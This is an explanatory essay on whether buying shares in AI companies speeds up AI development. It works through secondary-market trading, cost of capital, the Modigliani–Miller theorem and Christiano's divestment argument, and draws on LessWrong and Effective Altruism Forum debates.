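# Does Buying AI Stocks Speed Up AI?

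## How a share purchase could reach an AI laboratory

Some investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable within a few years but would prefer that it took longer, because they think a slower pace leaves more time to make the technology safe. Their forecast gives them a reason to buy shares in the companies that build AI systems or supply the chips, but they may also have a reason not to if buying shares helps those companies go faster. An investor who is confident that shares of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, will rise a great deal might therefore decide not to buy them.

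Members of LessWrong, a web forum that discusses risks from AI at length, disagree about whether that sacrifice achieves anything. In 2026, a user called ashl wrote that many people think an individual's investment in the big listed technology companies adds nothing meaningful to those risks. ashl argued that the effect is small but real, because a purchase supports the share price, a higher share price helps the company borrow, and the borrowing pays for more data centres. One person replied that investing might do some harm, but that the investor could do far more good by buying the shares and donating the profits. Each view depends on what happens after somebody pays for a share, and the payment usually goes to the share's previous owner rather than to the company.

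### Shares and the cost of capital

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to a fraction of any profits the company pays out, and usually to a vote. The company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence.

In the primary market, a company sells new shares or bonds and receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares with one another, and the company receives nothing. Both kinds of sale took place in November 2026, when Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold 1.103 billion of them, for about $91.6 billion before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds, nearly $2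 billion.

Trading on the Nasdaq then began at $111.50 a share and ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A buyer at the opening price paid $28.50 more than the offer price, and all $111.50 went to whoever sold the share. The offering had valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, so the 17% rise by the close added roughly $250 billion to its market value, none of which Anthropic could spend.

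The two markets are less separate than this example suggests. In an "at-the-market" programme, a company gradually sells new shares through ordinary trading at the current market price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans for a $40 billion programme of this kind in June 2026, according to CNA's *Alphabet plans to raise $80 billion for AI goals*. While such a programme runs, someone who buys Alphabet shares through a broker may be buying them from Alphabet without knowing it. Not all the money from new shares goes directly into computers. Alphabet earmarked about $30 billion of the programme for taxes due when its employees receive shares, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). However, raising money for taxes frees other cash for data centres.

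A company may also receive the cash some time after investors buy the shares. When Meta (2026) announced a sale of common stock in October, it arranged the deal as a forward sale, in which banks sell shares to investors immediately and Meta delivers its new shares and collects the cash at a later settlement.

The cost of capital is the yearly return a company must offer investors to obtain their money. For a bond, which is a loan that investors can trade, the cost is the interest. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in late October 2026, and on the part due in 2066 it pays 1.05 percentage points more than the US government does. A 40-year Alphabet bond traded at about 1.33 percentage points above government debt. These figures come from *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, which notes that the two bonds are not identical deals. Taken at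 face value, the gap of 0.28 percentage points is worth $2.8 million a year on every billion dollars borrowed.

Companies pay no interest on shares, but issuing them still has a cost. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 per share every year. If they pay $100 for a share, they require a return of 5%; if they pay $125, they accept 4%. That required return is the company's cost of equity capital, so if the profit forecast stays the same, a higher share price means a lower cost. The company can then raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares. Alphabet sold about 14.2 million Class A shares to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway at $351.81 each, raising $5 billion. At that day's closing price of $376.37, it would have needed to sell only about 13.3 million, and the existing owners would have kept a slightly larger part of the company.

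Leverage is investment exposure larger than the investor's own money. Suppose a person with $10,000 borrows another $10,000 and buys $20,000 of shares. If the price rises by 10%, they make $2,000, a 20% gain on their own money before interest, but if the price halves, they lose the original $10,000. Options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price before a set date) and leveraged funds can have a similar effect without a personal loan.

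### The companies and their sources of money

Most of the spending on AI infrastructure passes through the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and factories) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

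Until recently they could pay for this out of what their businesses earned. Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) at $62 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Globes, citing a Reuters analysis, reported that a group that also includes the software company Oracle had $556.9 billion of capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 and $542.9 billion of cash from operations. This was the first time the group's spending had exceeded its cash from operations in a series that starts in 2011. Microsoft's cash from operations still exceeded its capital expenditure.

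Technology companies are using outside money to fill the gap in funding for AI infrastructure. Meta intends to pay for its investments with a mix of operating cash, debt, partnerships and new equity, and its plan for share sales reached $97.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Alphabet had enlarged its plan to $84.75 billion in June. Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and securities, but argues that the AI boom now depends on the willingness of capital markets to fund it.

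Chip companies come next in the supply chain. Nvidia and AMD design processors, TSMC manufactures them, and Micron makes memory. These companies grow mainly through orders from hyperscalers and laboratories, and they currently seem to have money to spare. Alongside Anthropic's IPO, the four companies, the chip designer Broadcom, Google and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the offer price. Nvidia also said it would put $3 billion into Meta's offering. Reuters noted the worry that money is circulating within the industry as suppliers finance their own customers. Such financing also means that a company whose shares an investor buys can help pay for AI without building it.

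A smaller group of companies buys chips and rents out the computing power. They have no search engine or shopping business to fund the purchases, and they tend to borrow heavily, often using the chips and their customer contracts as collateral. Companies can also lease chips. SpaceX, which builds AI as well as rockets, arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments of about $40 billion.

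Finally, there are the AI laboratories, which train the most capable models. Some are part of a hyperscaler, as Google's and Meta's are. Few companies have ever depended on investors as much as the independent ones have. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, but it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and had committed to pay more than $70 billion for computing power over the following twelve months. Some of the investors' money comes from hyperscalers. In April, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with three quarters of it conditional on performance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has delayed its own IPO, so the public can invest in it only indirectly, through companies and funds that own part of it.

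### The chain from purchase to capability

The sequence in ashl's post runs from purchase to share price to borrowing to spending. To answer the question that worries investors, it needs one more link, from spending to the date when AI systems gain some ability. In this debate, "AI timelines" are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, such as being able to do most office jobs. People who say an investment "shortens timelines" mean that it brings forward the actual date when AI reaches that level.

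The whole chain then has four steps (purchase, share price, company spending, date of a capability), and its effect is a product:

**time saved = purchase × price multiplier × pass-through × time saved per dollar spent**

"Saved" here is from the developers' point of view; the worried investor would count it as time lost.

The purchase is the number of dollars the investor adds to demand for the company's shares. The price multiplier is the number of dollars of market value added for each dollar of net purchases. It counts the value of the whole company, including shares that nobody traded, so it need not be below one. Pass-through is the number of dollars of extra yearly AI spending for each dollar of added market value. It covers everything a high share price does for a company, from cheaper fundraising to paying staff in stock. The last factor is how much earlier the capability arrives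 for each extra dollar of yearly spending.

The units cancel as they should:

days = dollars bought × (dollars of market value ÷ dollars bought) × (dollars of yearly spending ÷ dollars of market value) × (days ÷ dollars of yearly spending)

Because the factors multiply, the result is zero if any factor is zero, and a tenfold error in one factor makes the result wrong by the same proportion. This helps to show which factor people disagree about. A person who believes that other traders immediately push the price back to where it was is claiming that the price multiplier is zero. ashl set out to rebut a different argument, that Google and Microsoft have such large reserves that they will spend as much as they like on AI whatever investors do. This amounts to claiming that pass-through is zero. The share and bond sales of 2026 weaken the argument's premise, since most of these companies now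 use outside money, but they do not establish that any of the companies would have built more if its share price had been slightly higher.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It treats each factor as a constant, which is reasonable for a personal account but doubtful for a $100 billion purchase, where the first billion might move the price or the spending by more or less than the last. It also covers only purchases in the secondary market. A buyer of new shares pays the company directly, so the effect depends first on how much more the company raised because that buyer took part.

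### The counterfactual effect

A person who bought $10,000 of shares in Anthropic's IPO probably didn't increase the amount the company raised, even though almost all of that money went to Anthropic. The shares opened a third above the $83 offer price, which suggests that many people who wanted them at $83 couldn't get them. If this buyer had stayed away, one of those people would probably have bought the same shares at the same price.

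The relevant effect is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happens if the investor buys and what would have happened otherwise, including what the investor would have done with the money. Someone who moves $10,000 into Nvidia from an index fund that already had 8% of its assets in Nvidia adds $9,200 to the demand for the shares and withdraws a little from every other company in the fund, some of which also build AI. The effect also includes the eventual sale. An investor who buys now and sells in five years pushes the price up at first and down later, and the sale offsets some of the purchase's effect if the company is still raising money by then.

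Other people also respond to the purchase. The seller now has cash, and may spend it on a house or invest it in a rival AI company. Because the price has risen slightly for no reason connected with the business, some other investors buy less or sell shares they hold. Conversely, when worried investors stay out, the shares become slightly cheaper and people without those worries buy them. How completely these reactions offset the original purchase is an empirical question, and the answer determines the size of the price multiplier.

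When its share price rises, a company can sell fewer shares to raise the same amount, or sell the same number and raise more. Meta sold 40 million shares at $625 each, raising $25 billion. At $650, it could have raised the same sum with about 38.5 million shares, which would have benefited its existing owners without funding anything more. It could also have sold the same 40 million shares and collected $26 billion. There is some evidence that companies take the larger sum when demand is strong. Meta had asked for $22.5 billion a day earlier, and Anthropic sold far more shares than it first planned, at a price above the $70 to $78 range it had set. In both cases, though, the company was responding to the combined demand of all buyers. A company that thinks its shares are too cheap can instead buy some back, using cash that might have gone into data centres. Neither Meta nor Alphabet did so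 in the first nine months of 2026, and buybacks across the five companies in Globes' figures fell by 83%.

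## The view that a small investor's purchase changes nothing

In 2023, someone sold their shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview about the dangers of AI, then asked on LessWrong whether any AI investment was ethically safe. They hadn't expected the sale to change the course of AI. One commenter on the thread, *Ethical AI investments?*, agreed that the sale hadn't done so, and thought that anyone without a very large amount of money could reasonably treat the effect of their investments as zero.

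People give three arguments that a small investor's purchase changes nothing: the company gets no money when investors trade its shares, professional traders undo any effect a small buyer has on the price, and the richest companies already spend as much on AI as they can use. These arguments often appear together, but they have different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

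### The secondary-market argument

When one investor buys Alphabet shares from another, Alphabet receives none of the money. The philosopher William MacAskill contrasted divestment with consumer boycotts in *Does divestment work?* (2015), a New Yorker article that NextBillion (2015) reprinted in part. People who switch from Coke to Pepsi reduce Coca-Cola's sales, but people who swap Coca-Cola shares for PepsiCo shares mainly change who owns the two companies. A commenter in the LessWrong thread applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that buying a computer probably helps Nvidia more than buying its shares, because the computer adds to demand for chips.

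To conclude that the purchase has no effect, one must also assume that a higher share price does nothing for the company. The commenter who favoured treating the effect as zero listed three ways a higher price might help: when the company sells new shares, when it uses shares to pay employees or buy another business, and when it borrows, since lenders see a more valuable company as less likely to default.

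Oliver Habryka, Will Eden and others discussed these links in *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue about investing before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Eden, a biotech investor, thought the connection between buying a company's existing shares and advancing its interests was very loose, but not zero. He doubted that a high share price would speed up a company that had sold no shares since its IPO. Another participant answered that most big technology companies issue new shares to their staff every year.

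So the secondary-market argument shows only that the buyer doesn't fund the company directly. The buyer might still help the company by raising its share price, unless the price returns to its earlier level or the company wouldn't benefit from a higher one.

### The price-target argument

Professional investors, such as hedge fund managers, often estimate a share's value from forecasts of the company's profits. Suppose several funds value a share at $100, and a small investor's order pushes the price to $100.05. Nothing about the company has changed, so the funds sell until the price is back at $100. The small investor now owns shares that a fund used to own, and the fund has the cash. If the small investor had sold shares instead, the funds would have bought them.

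MacAskill used this reasoning against divestment, which means selling or refusing to hold a company's securities because of what the company does. In his example, a university sells ExxonMobil shares for $9 when the market price is $10. Someone who doesn't share the university's objections buys them and resells them for $10, and ExxonMobil loses nothing. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Should I divest from AI*, the economist James Miller has argued similarly elsewhere on the site that traders looking for a profit can counteract any fall in price that divestment causes, and that large listed companies attract plenty of these traders. John Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful*, described this as the typical view among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

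The price returns all the way only if the funds are willing to sell as many shares as the small investor wants at no higher price. Economists call this perfectly elastic demand. The funds must also recognize that the purchase reflects no news about the company, or they might raise their own estimates of its value.

Probably nobody corrects a five-cent error deliberately. Funds disagree about the value of a company like Nvidia by far more than that, and a manager whose estimate could easily be wrong by $10 has no reason to care about five cents. A more realistic version of the argument is that many funds hold slightly fewer shares when the price is slightly higher, and its strength depends on how many fewer they hold.

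Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion, and its professional owners would together sell $1 billion of shares if the price rose by 0.1%. A net purchase of $1 billion would then raise the price by 0.1%, which adds $4 billion to the company's market value, a price multiplier of four. For the multiplier to be 0.01, the same 0.1% rise would have to make the owners sell $400 billion of shares, a tenth of the company. The price-target argument therefore holds only if traders are almost indifferent to how much of the company they own, as well as quick to respond and well funded.

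Some evidence from divestment supports this view. MacAskill cited a study of the campaign against apartheid South Africa that found no discernible effect on share prices, and Stanford Business reported research suggesting that an overwhelming majority of investors would have to divest before companies suffered much. But an effect can exist even if it is too small to detect in a market.

Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, also concluded that divestment affects the price only temporarily, but for a different reason. In their model, a successful campaign lowers the price, and investors who divest earn lower and riskier returns than those who don't. Their share of wealth therefore shrinks over time, and so does their influence on the price. This is weaker support for the view than it first appears, because the campaign has to move the price before the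 effect can fade. Wealth also tends to take years to shift between groups of investors, which may be too slow to matter for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

### GameStop and Tesla

People who doubt the price-target argument often mention GameStop, an American chain of video-game shops. In January 2021, small investors encouraging one another online helped push its shares from below $20 to above $300, although its business had barely changed. Hedge funds that had bet on a fall lost so much that some had to buy shares to close their positions, which pushed the price up further. Professional traders didn't bring the price back down to its earlier level before GameStop raised more than $1 billion later that year by selling new shares at prices far above those of early January.

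The GameStop episode shows that professional investors don't always set the price and that other buyers sometimes matter, but it is a poor guide to what one person's purchase of Microsoft shares does. GameStop was worth little more than $1 billion at the start of 2021, less than a thousandth of Microsoft's value at the time, and a very large number of people were buying at once.

Tesla is much larger than GameStop, and its shares have long been popular with individuals. In August 2020 it announced a stock split, in which each share becomes several shares worth proportionately less, and its price rose sharply over the following weeks. A split gives nobody a larger claim on the company's profits, so traders with fixed price targets should have ignored it, though they may have read it as a sign that the managers were confident. Ordinary people's enthusiasm for Tesla shares might also predict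 sales of Tesla cars, in which case a professional who raises a price target in response is reacting to information. Tesla is therefore weaker evidence than GameStop, even though it is closer in size to the companies that matter for AI.

### The unlimited-cash argument

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz told readers who feared AI not to invest in an AI company that "could plausibly be funding constrained". He thought investment normally gives such companies more money and ambition, and so accelerates AI. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because he thought they had "essentially unlimited cash" and that their share prices therefore had little or no effect on their funding. He explicitly excluded Meta, Facebook's owner, from this exception.

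Others made similar claims that year. A commenter in *Ethical AI investments?* guessed that Google was already spending as much as it effectively could, and that it lacked talented people and good research directions instead of money. In the dialogue about AGI investing, one participant argued that Nvidia, too, would expand as fast as its production capacity allowed, whatever investors did. They thought that even share-based pay made little difference, because companies this rich would offer whatever it took to hire the people they wanted.

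The argument assumes that a company has more money than good uses for it, so an extra dollar stays in the bank or goes back to shareholders. This was a reasonable description of some companies in early 2023, but calling their money "unlimited" was always an exaggeration. The big technology companies were laying off thousands of people at the time, partly to satisfy shareholders who wanted higher profits. Their borrowing has also grown a great deal since then.

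Zvi's mention of ambition raises a separate problem. Even at a company that already has enough cash to expand, managers may take a rising share price as a sign that investors approve of their plans, and expand those plans.

Zvi's advice is hard to reconcile with the price-target argument. If traders always restored the price, buying the listed shares of a company short of funds would be as harmless as buying Microsoft's, and he would have no reason to treat the two differently.

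### The Modigliani–Miller theorem

A 1958 theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller gives some theoretical support to the unlimited-cash argument. Under certain assumptions, a company's total value depends on the profits its business will earn and how risky they are, and is the same whether it raised money by borrowing or by selling shares.

Suppose two companies own identical data centres, each expected to earn $100 million a year. One has no debt, and its shares are worth $1 billion. The other owes $400 million at 5% interest. According to the theorem, the indebted company's shares and debt must together also be worth $1 billion, so its shares must be worth $600 million.

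To see why, suppose those shares were worth $650 million instead. Someone who owned 1% of them would have $6.5 million of shares and receive 1% of the profits after interest, or $800,000 a year. They could sell the shares, borrow $4 million at 5%, and buy 1% of the company without debt for $10 million. They would then receive $1 million a year and pay $200,000 in interest, so they would still make $800,000 a year, and they would have $500,000 in cash left over. Other shareholders would do the same until the price difference disappeared.

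The indebted company's shareholders expect $80 million a year on shares worth $600 million, a return of 13.3%, and its lenders get 5%. The average, weighted by the value of the shares and the debt, is 10%, the same return that shareholders in the other company expect. Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders, but borrowing makes the shares riskier, which raises the return shareholders expect, and the two effects cancel out.

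Both companies should therefore build another data centre of the same kind if it will return at least 10%, however they pay for it. The theorem assumes that share prices match what the business is worth, but similar reasoning applies if enthusiastic buyers push the price too high. The company can sell some overpriced shares and put the money into government bonds, so it has no need to build a data centre that will return only 6%.

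But investors can influence what gets built even if all of Modigliani and Miller's assumptions hold. If people become so keen to own AI companies that they accept a 9% return instead of 10% on this kind of business, and this lasts, a data centre expected to return 9.5% becomes worth building. The theorem is about the mix of debt and shares, but the worried investor's question is about the overall return that investors require.

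The assumptions are also strict. They rule out taxes, bankruptcy costs and fees for trading or issuing securities. They also require that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies, that everyone has the same information, and that the way a company raises money doesn't change what its business earns. In reality, many governments let companies deduct interest from taxable profits, and managers usually know more about their projects than outside investors do. Those investors therefore tend to ask for a higher return, which makes a company's own cash cheaper than money raised from them.

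If the theorem held exactly, no company would lack money for a good project, because investors would recognise the project and fund it. Zvi's distinction between Microsoft and a company that needs money makes sense only because the theorem's assumptions fail. So a person can't use the theorem to argue that funding doesn't matter in general and then say that Microsoft is special because it has cash.

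### What remains if one argument fails

If traders fully restore the price, buying existing shares does nothing for any listed company, even one desperate for money. This price-target argument doesn't cover someone who buys new shares from the company itself. The unlimited-cash argument does, but only for rich companies, because a company with more money than it can use would add the payment to its reserves. Either argument would have been enough for Microsoft in early 2023, so a critic had to refute both. For a listed AI laboratory that still depends on investors, the view holds only if traders fully restore the price.

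Both arguments can also be mostly right. If traders undo 90% of a purchase's effect on the price, and the company's spending responds only a tenth as much as a poorer company's would, the purchase still has 1% of the effect on spending that it would otherwise have had.

### A negligible effect and no effect

The commenter who wanted to treat the effect as zero also tried to estimate it, starting with an upper limit. They argued that Microsoft can't gain more than $1,000 when somebody buys $1,000 of its shares, because otherwise it would profit from buying its own shares and would keep buying until the gain fell to $1,000. But this limit applies only to Microsoft's gain, and a company that gets slightly better financing terms might decide to raise and spend much more money.

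They then supposed that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares, which traded at about $300 each, lowers the price by one cent for a month. They guessed that a $200 fall would raise Microsoft's interest rate from 2% to 4%, so a one-cent fall would raise it by 0.0001 percentage points. On about $60 billion of debt, that increase would cost Microsoft $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes to AI, the sale would reduce its AI spending by $500.

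As the commenter admitted, most of these numbers are guesses. Some are probably much too high. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall would take $74 million off its market value, or almost $250 for each dollar of shares sold. Others may be too low. Someone replied that Microsoft would plausibly spend most of an extra dollar on AI even if it spent little of its average dollar that way, which would bring the answer closer to $5,000. The estimate also leaves out the effect on share sales and staff pay. Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, so on the commenter's rough model a lower price saved it money. Whatever the right figure is, the commenter's own estimate of $500 is above zero, and the commenter claimed only that it was too small to worry about.

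Share prices move in steps of about a cent, so a person who buys ten shares will usually see no change. Another commenter objected that a low probability of an effect doesn't make the expected effect negligible. If one purchase in a thousand takes the last shares on offer at the current price and pushes the price up by a cent, the average purchase raises it by a thousandth of a cent.

Few people think that purchases of every size are harmless. In Habryka and colleagues' dialogue, a participant who told a typical 28-year-old technology worker not to worry about this also encouraged billionaires to consider the social effects of their AI investments, because buying a share lowers the company's cost of capital. A $1 billion purchase adds as much demand as 100,000 purchases of $10,000 each. If none of those small purchases had any effect, together they would have none either. Perhaps traders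 can absorb only the first few hundred million dollars. A small purchase then has some chance of being one that they fail to absorb, since its buyer doesn't know how much other people are buying.

Considering a group's combined effect doesn't make each person's choice more important. A participant in *Should I divest from AI* said that LessWrong's members probably own millions of dollars of AI companies through index funds, and that the effect wasn't obviously negligible. But if 1,000 of them each avoid $10,000 of AI shares, they have roughly 1,000 times one person's effect and give up 1,000 times the returns.

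## The view that every purchase has a small but real effect

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *Analyzing divestment*, argued that selling shares in a harmful company can be a cheap way to reduce its activity. If he is right, buying shares should slightly increase that activity. Christiano thought that selling the first dollar of shares is extremely cost-effective, so many people should hold somewhat less of the companies they consider harmful. An AI-generated abstract of the essay gives these conclusions without the reasoning, which several readers explained when they discussed the essay.

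### Christiano's argument

The argument starts from the fact that investors dislike risk. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, used to believe that if he sold a $10 share, someone else would buy it for $10. After reading Christiano's essay, he realised that the tenth Google share a person buys is worth less to them than the first. A bad year for Google barely affects someone who owns one share, but someone with most of their savings in Google might have to retire later, so they want a lower price before they buy more.

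When one investor sells, other people must hold more of the company, and they will do so only at a slightly lower price. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, so a few projects that were barely worth doing no longer are.

The seller also loses something, because they now hold less of an investment they wanted. Suppose an investor has $10,000 in a company, the amount that suits them best. After allowing for risk, the first dollar was worth 5 cents a year more to them there than in their next-best investment. Each further dollar gained them slightly less, and the last gained them nothing. Selling $100 of shares would cost them about 2.5 cents a year, selling $1,000 would cost $2.50 a year, and selling everything would cost $250 a year.

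The cost grows with the square of the amount sold, but the effect on the company grows roughly in proportion to that amount. Selling a tenth of the holding has about a tenth of the effect of selling all of it, at a hundredth of the cost.

This is a reason to hold fewer shares, but only sometimes a reason to hold none. If the investor would pay 0.1 cents a year to prevent the harm from each dollar of shares, they should sell $200 of their $10,000 holding. They should sell everything only if they would pay at least 5 cents.

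Giving up the first dollar of AI shares is free only for someone who already holds the amount that suits them best. Someone who expects the shares to rise a lot, but has bought none for ethical reasons, has also given up the most valuable dollars. In the example, buying $9,000 of shares instead of the full $10,000 would give them 99% of the benefit and avoid a tenth of the harm.

Christiano also thought that specialised "long/short" funds could make divestment easier and more effective. Such a fund would presumably bet against the harmful companies by selling borrowed shares, and buy other shares that tend to rise and fall with them, so that its clients would give up less by divesting. This would be awkward to do with AI companies, since the shares that move most closely with Nvidia's tend to belong to other companies that profit from AI.

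### An example with 25 investors

In a LessWrong discussion of Shlegeris's change of mind, one commenter imagined 25 investors who each own four of a company's 100 shares. One of them, Alice, decides that the company is immoral and sells. The others don't want a fifth share as much as they wanted their fourth, so the price has to fall.

The commenter gave no prices, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each share will pay $100 on average in a year's time and nothing after that. Because of the risk, the price per share that an investor will pay for a little more stock is $100 minus $1 for every share they already own. With four shares each, the price is $96. If the remaining 24 investors divide Alice's shares equally, they have about 4.17 each, and the price is $95.83.

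| Investors | Shares each | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3.85 | $96.15 | 4.0% |
| 25 | 4 | $96.00 | 4.2% |
| 24 | 4.17 | $95.83 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 5 | $95.00 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 10 | $90.00 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 20 | $80.00 | 25.0% |

The expected return is the company's cost of equity capital. Alice's sale raises it from about 4.17% to 4.35%, so an equally risky project that would return 4.25% is no longer worth doing. If a 26th investor arrives instead, the cost of capital falls, and some projects with slightly lower returns become worthwhile.

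Alice sold shares that had been worth $384, and the company's market value fell by about $17, so the price multiplier is roughly 0.04. That number depends on the invented assumption that each extra share is worth $1 less to its holder. If each were worth $5 less, the multiplier would be about 0.26. An estimate for a real company needs evidence on how much its investors dislike risk.

Another person in the discussion couldn't see why the lower price would last. If Alice's sale has made the shares cheaper than they are worth, why doesn't somebody buy them until the price is back at $96? All 24 of the others do buy more when the price falls, and $95.83 is the price after they have done so. At $96, each of them would want only four shares, so nobody would own the four that Alice sold.

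Arbitrage (buying what seems too cheap and selling what seems too expensive) does make the price change smaller, especially when many people can take part. If 1,000 investors shared the same 100 shares, the price would be $99.90, and one investor's departure would lower it by about a hundredth of a cent. The multiplier would be 0.001. It would be zero only if somebody with enough money to buy the whole company were completely indifferent to risk, and so would pay $100 for every share no matter who else sold.

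Professional traders can also reduce their risk by hedging, which means making a second investment that offsets the first. A fund that sells Nvidia shares to a small buyer might buy AMD shares so that it still gains if demand for chips rises. The hedge makes the fund willing to sell more Nvidia shares, so Nvidia's price rises less, but it also pushes up AMD's price. For someone worried about AI in general, part of the purchase's effect has just moved to another chip designer.

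One sceptic told Shlegeris that he had been wrong to change his mind and that divestment has "no or negligible effect", but then wrote that one investor's sale does lower the price, by an amount too small to matter. Christiano could agree that the amount is tiny, but he claims that the seller's cost can be even smaller.

### Purchases that tip a decision

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar argument about AI shares in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a discussion of how to profit from AGI. One commenter wrote that buying a listed company's shares raises the price of its shares and bonds "in expectation", which helps the company raise money on better terms.

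The view is about the effect "in expectation" because companies decide on whole data centres, and don't add a tiny fraction of one each time their share price rises slightly. Most purchases therefore change no decision, but one that does may have a very large effect.

Suppose a company worth $4 trillion will build an extra $10 billion data centre if its market value is above a certain level on the day it decides. An investor thinks that level is equally likely to be anywhere between $3.8 trillion and $4.2 trillion. If a $10,000 purchase adds $10,000 to the company's market value, it has a 1 in 40 million chance of pushing the value above the level. Multiplying that chance by $10 billion gives an average of $250 in extra spending, even though the purchase almost certainly has no effect.

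Managers may ignore small changes, but this matters no more than share prices moving in steps of a cent. If a finance department rounds its estimated cost of capital to the nearest half a percentage point, a purchase will very occasionally lower the figure from 8.5% to 8%, far more than the purchase would justify by itself.

The average effect is zero if no company is close to changing its decision. A company that can't get any more chips or electricity this year won't build more at any plausible share price, and an investor who knows this can ignore the chance of tipping its decision this year. In the example, the $250 comes entirely from the assumption that the company's plans depend on its market value. Applying this argument to AI requires evidence that companies like Microsoft and Nvidia sometimes change their plans when their share prices move.

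The commenter who made the point about expectation didn't think it should stop anyone from investing. They guessed that effective altruists own so little of these companies that even their combined effect on AI would be negligible. Another commenter also leaned towards thinking investing was fairly harmless, but they were surprised by the size of the effect in Christiano's analysis and said they could easily be wrong.

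### Hillebrandt's replies

Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote a report on impact investing with John Halstead, disagreed with Christiano in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubted that divestment moves prices much, and thought it would have little effect on production even if it did. He accepted that the first dollar of divestment is free, but argued that the cost rises quickly after that and that the money could achieve more elsewhere.

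His doubt about prices is reasonable if he means that the effect is small, because the remaining investors in the example absorb most, but not all, of Alice's sale.

Hillebrandt's reasons for doubting the effect on production were versions of the secondary-market and unlimited-cash arguments. But even a company with plenty of cash has to choose between uses for it, such as building a data centre or buying back its own shares. When the share price falls, the expected return on a buyback rises, so a company that wants to do well by its shareholders should be a little more reluctant to build. Managers may not think this way, and many seem to prefer running a bigger company. Hillebrandt's point is also weaker now that several of the largest AI companies rely on outside money.

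*Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) describes a model in which investors who refuse to hold harmful companies deprive them of capital, so the companies produce less and do less harm. Investors in the model can also choose to buy shares only if the company reforms. This lets the company expand, but gives it a reason to improve and earns the investor a profit. Investors who care less about profit are less likely to set this condition, so those who care most about the harm may prevent less of it.

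A very large fund might be able to bargain this way with an AI laboratory, but someone with $10,000 can't. Divestment without conditions could even backfire. In Davies and Van Wesep's model, standard executive pay schemes give managers an incentive to do more harm when investors divest.

Hillebrandt quoted Christiano as claiming that an investor can "sacrifice <$1 to reduce EvilCo's output by >$5", and found this unrealistically high. The sacrifice is what the investor loses by holding a less suitable portfolio, which may be far less than the value of the shares they sell. In the earlier example, selling $1,000 of shares costs $2.50 a year. To reach Christiano's ratio of five, output would have to fall by $12.50 a year, or 1.25 cents for each dollar of shares sold. Hillebrandt was right that costs rise with scale. If the effect per dollar stays the same, selling only $100 gives a ratio of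 50, and selling all $10,000 gives 0.5.

So a ratio of five can be right for a small reduction but far off for a complete exit. Many people could each make a small reduction, but that also gets more expensive as more join. When the number of investors in the table falls from 25 to 20, the expected return rises from 4.2% to 5.3%, and everyone who has sold gives up that higher return.

Fixed costs matter too. Hillebrandt noted that a divestment fund would be hard to set up and would appeal to few people. If it charged 1% a year, a client with $10,000 would pay $100, forty times what they would lose by selling $1,000 of shares themselves.

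Hillebrandt also suspected that a ratio this high would let companies dominate their markets by betting against their competitors' shares. That doesn't follow, because a company gains only a small part of what its rival loses. If a company gave up $1 to cut a rival's output by $5, picked up a fifth of the lost sales and made a 10% profit on them, it would gain 10 cents.

To compare divestment with other uses of money, he supposed that an industry loses $10 of revenue for every $1 investors sacrifice. The fossil fuel industry has about $10 trillion of revenue a year, so shutting it down would cost investors $1 trillion. He divided the industry's revenue by its yearly emissions of about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, got $285 a tonne, and concluded that divestment would be expensive, though he said he wasn't fully confident in the calculation. But $285 is the revenue lost per tonne, and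 investors would sacrifice a tenth of that, about $29, which is cheap compared with many climate policies.

His own point about rising costs also applies to this figure, so the first tonnes would cost much less than $29 and the last much more. Someone in the exchange used the same ratio to estimate that cutting the largest technology companies' output by 1% would cost around $10 billion, and thought there were probably better ways to spend the money.

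### Whether investors' money displaces or attracts other money

In 2026, a LessWrong user called DanielW asked why so many people who warn about AI also invest in it. Part of the discussion was about how other investors respond when one person invests.

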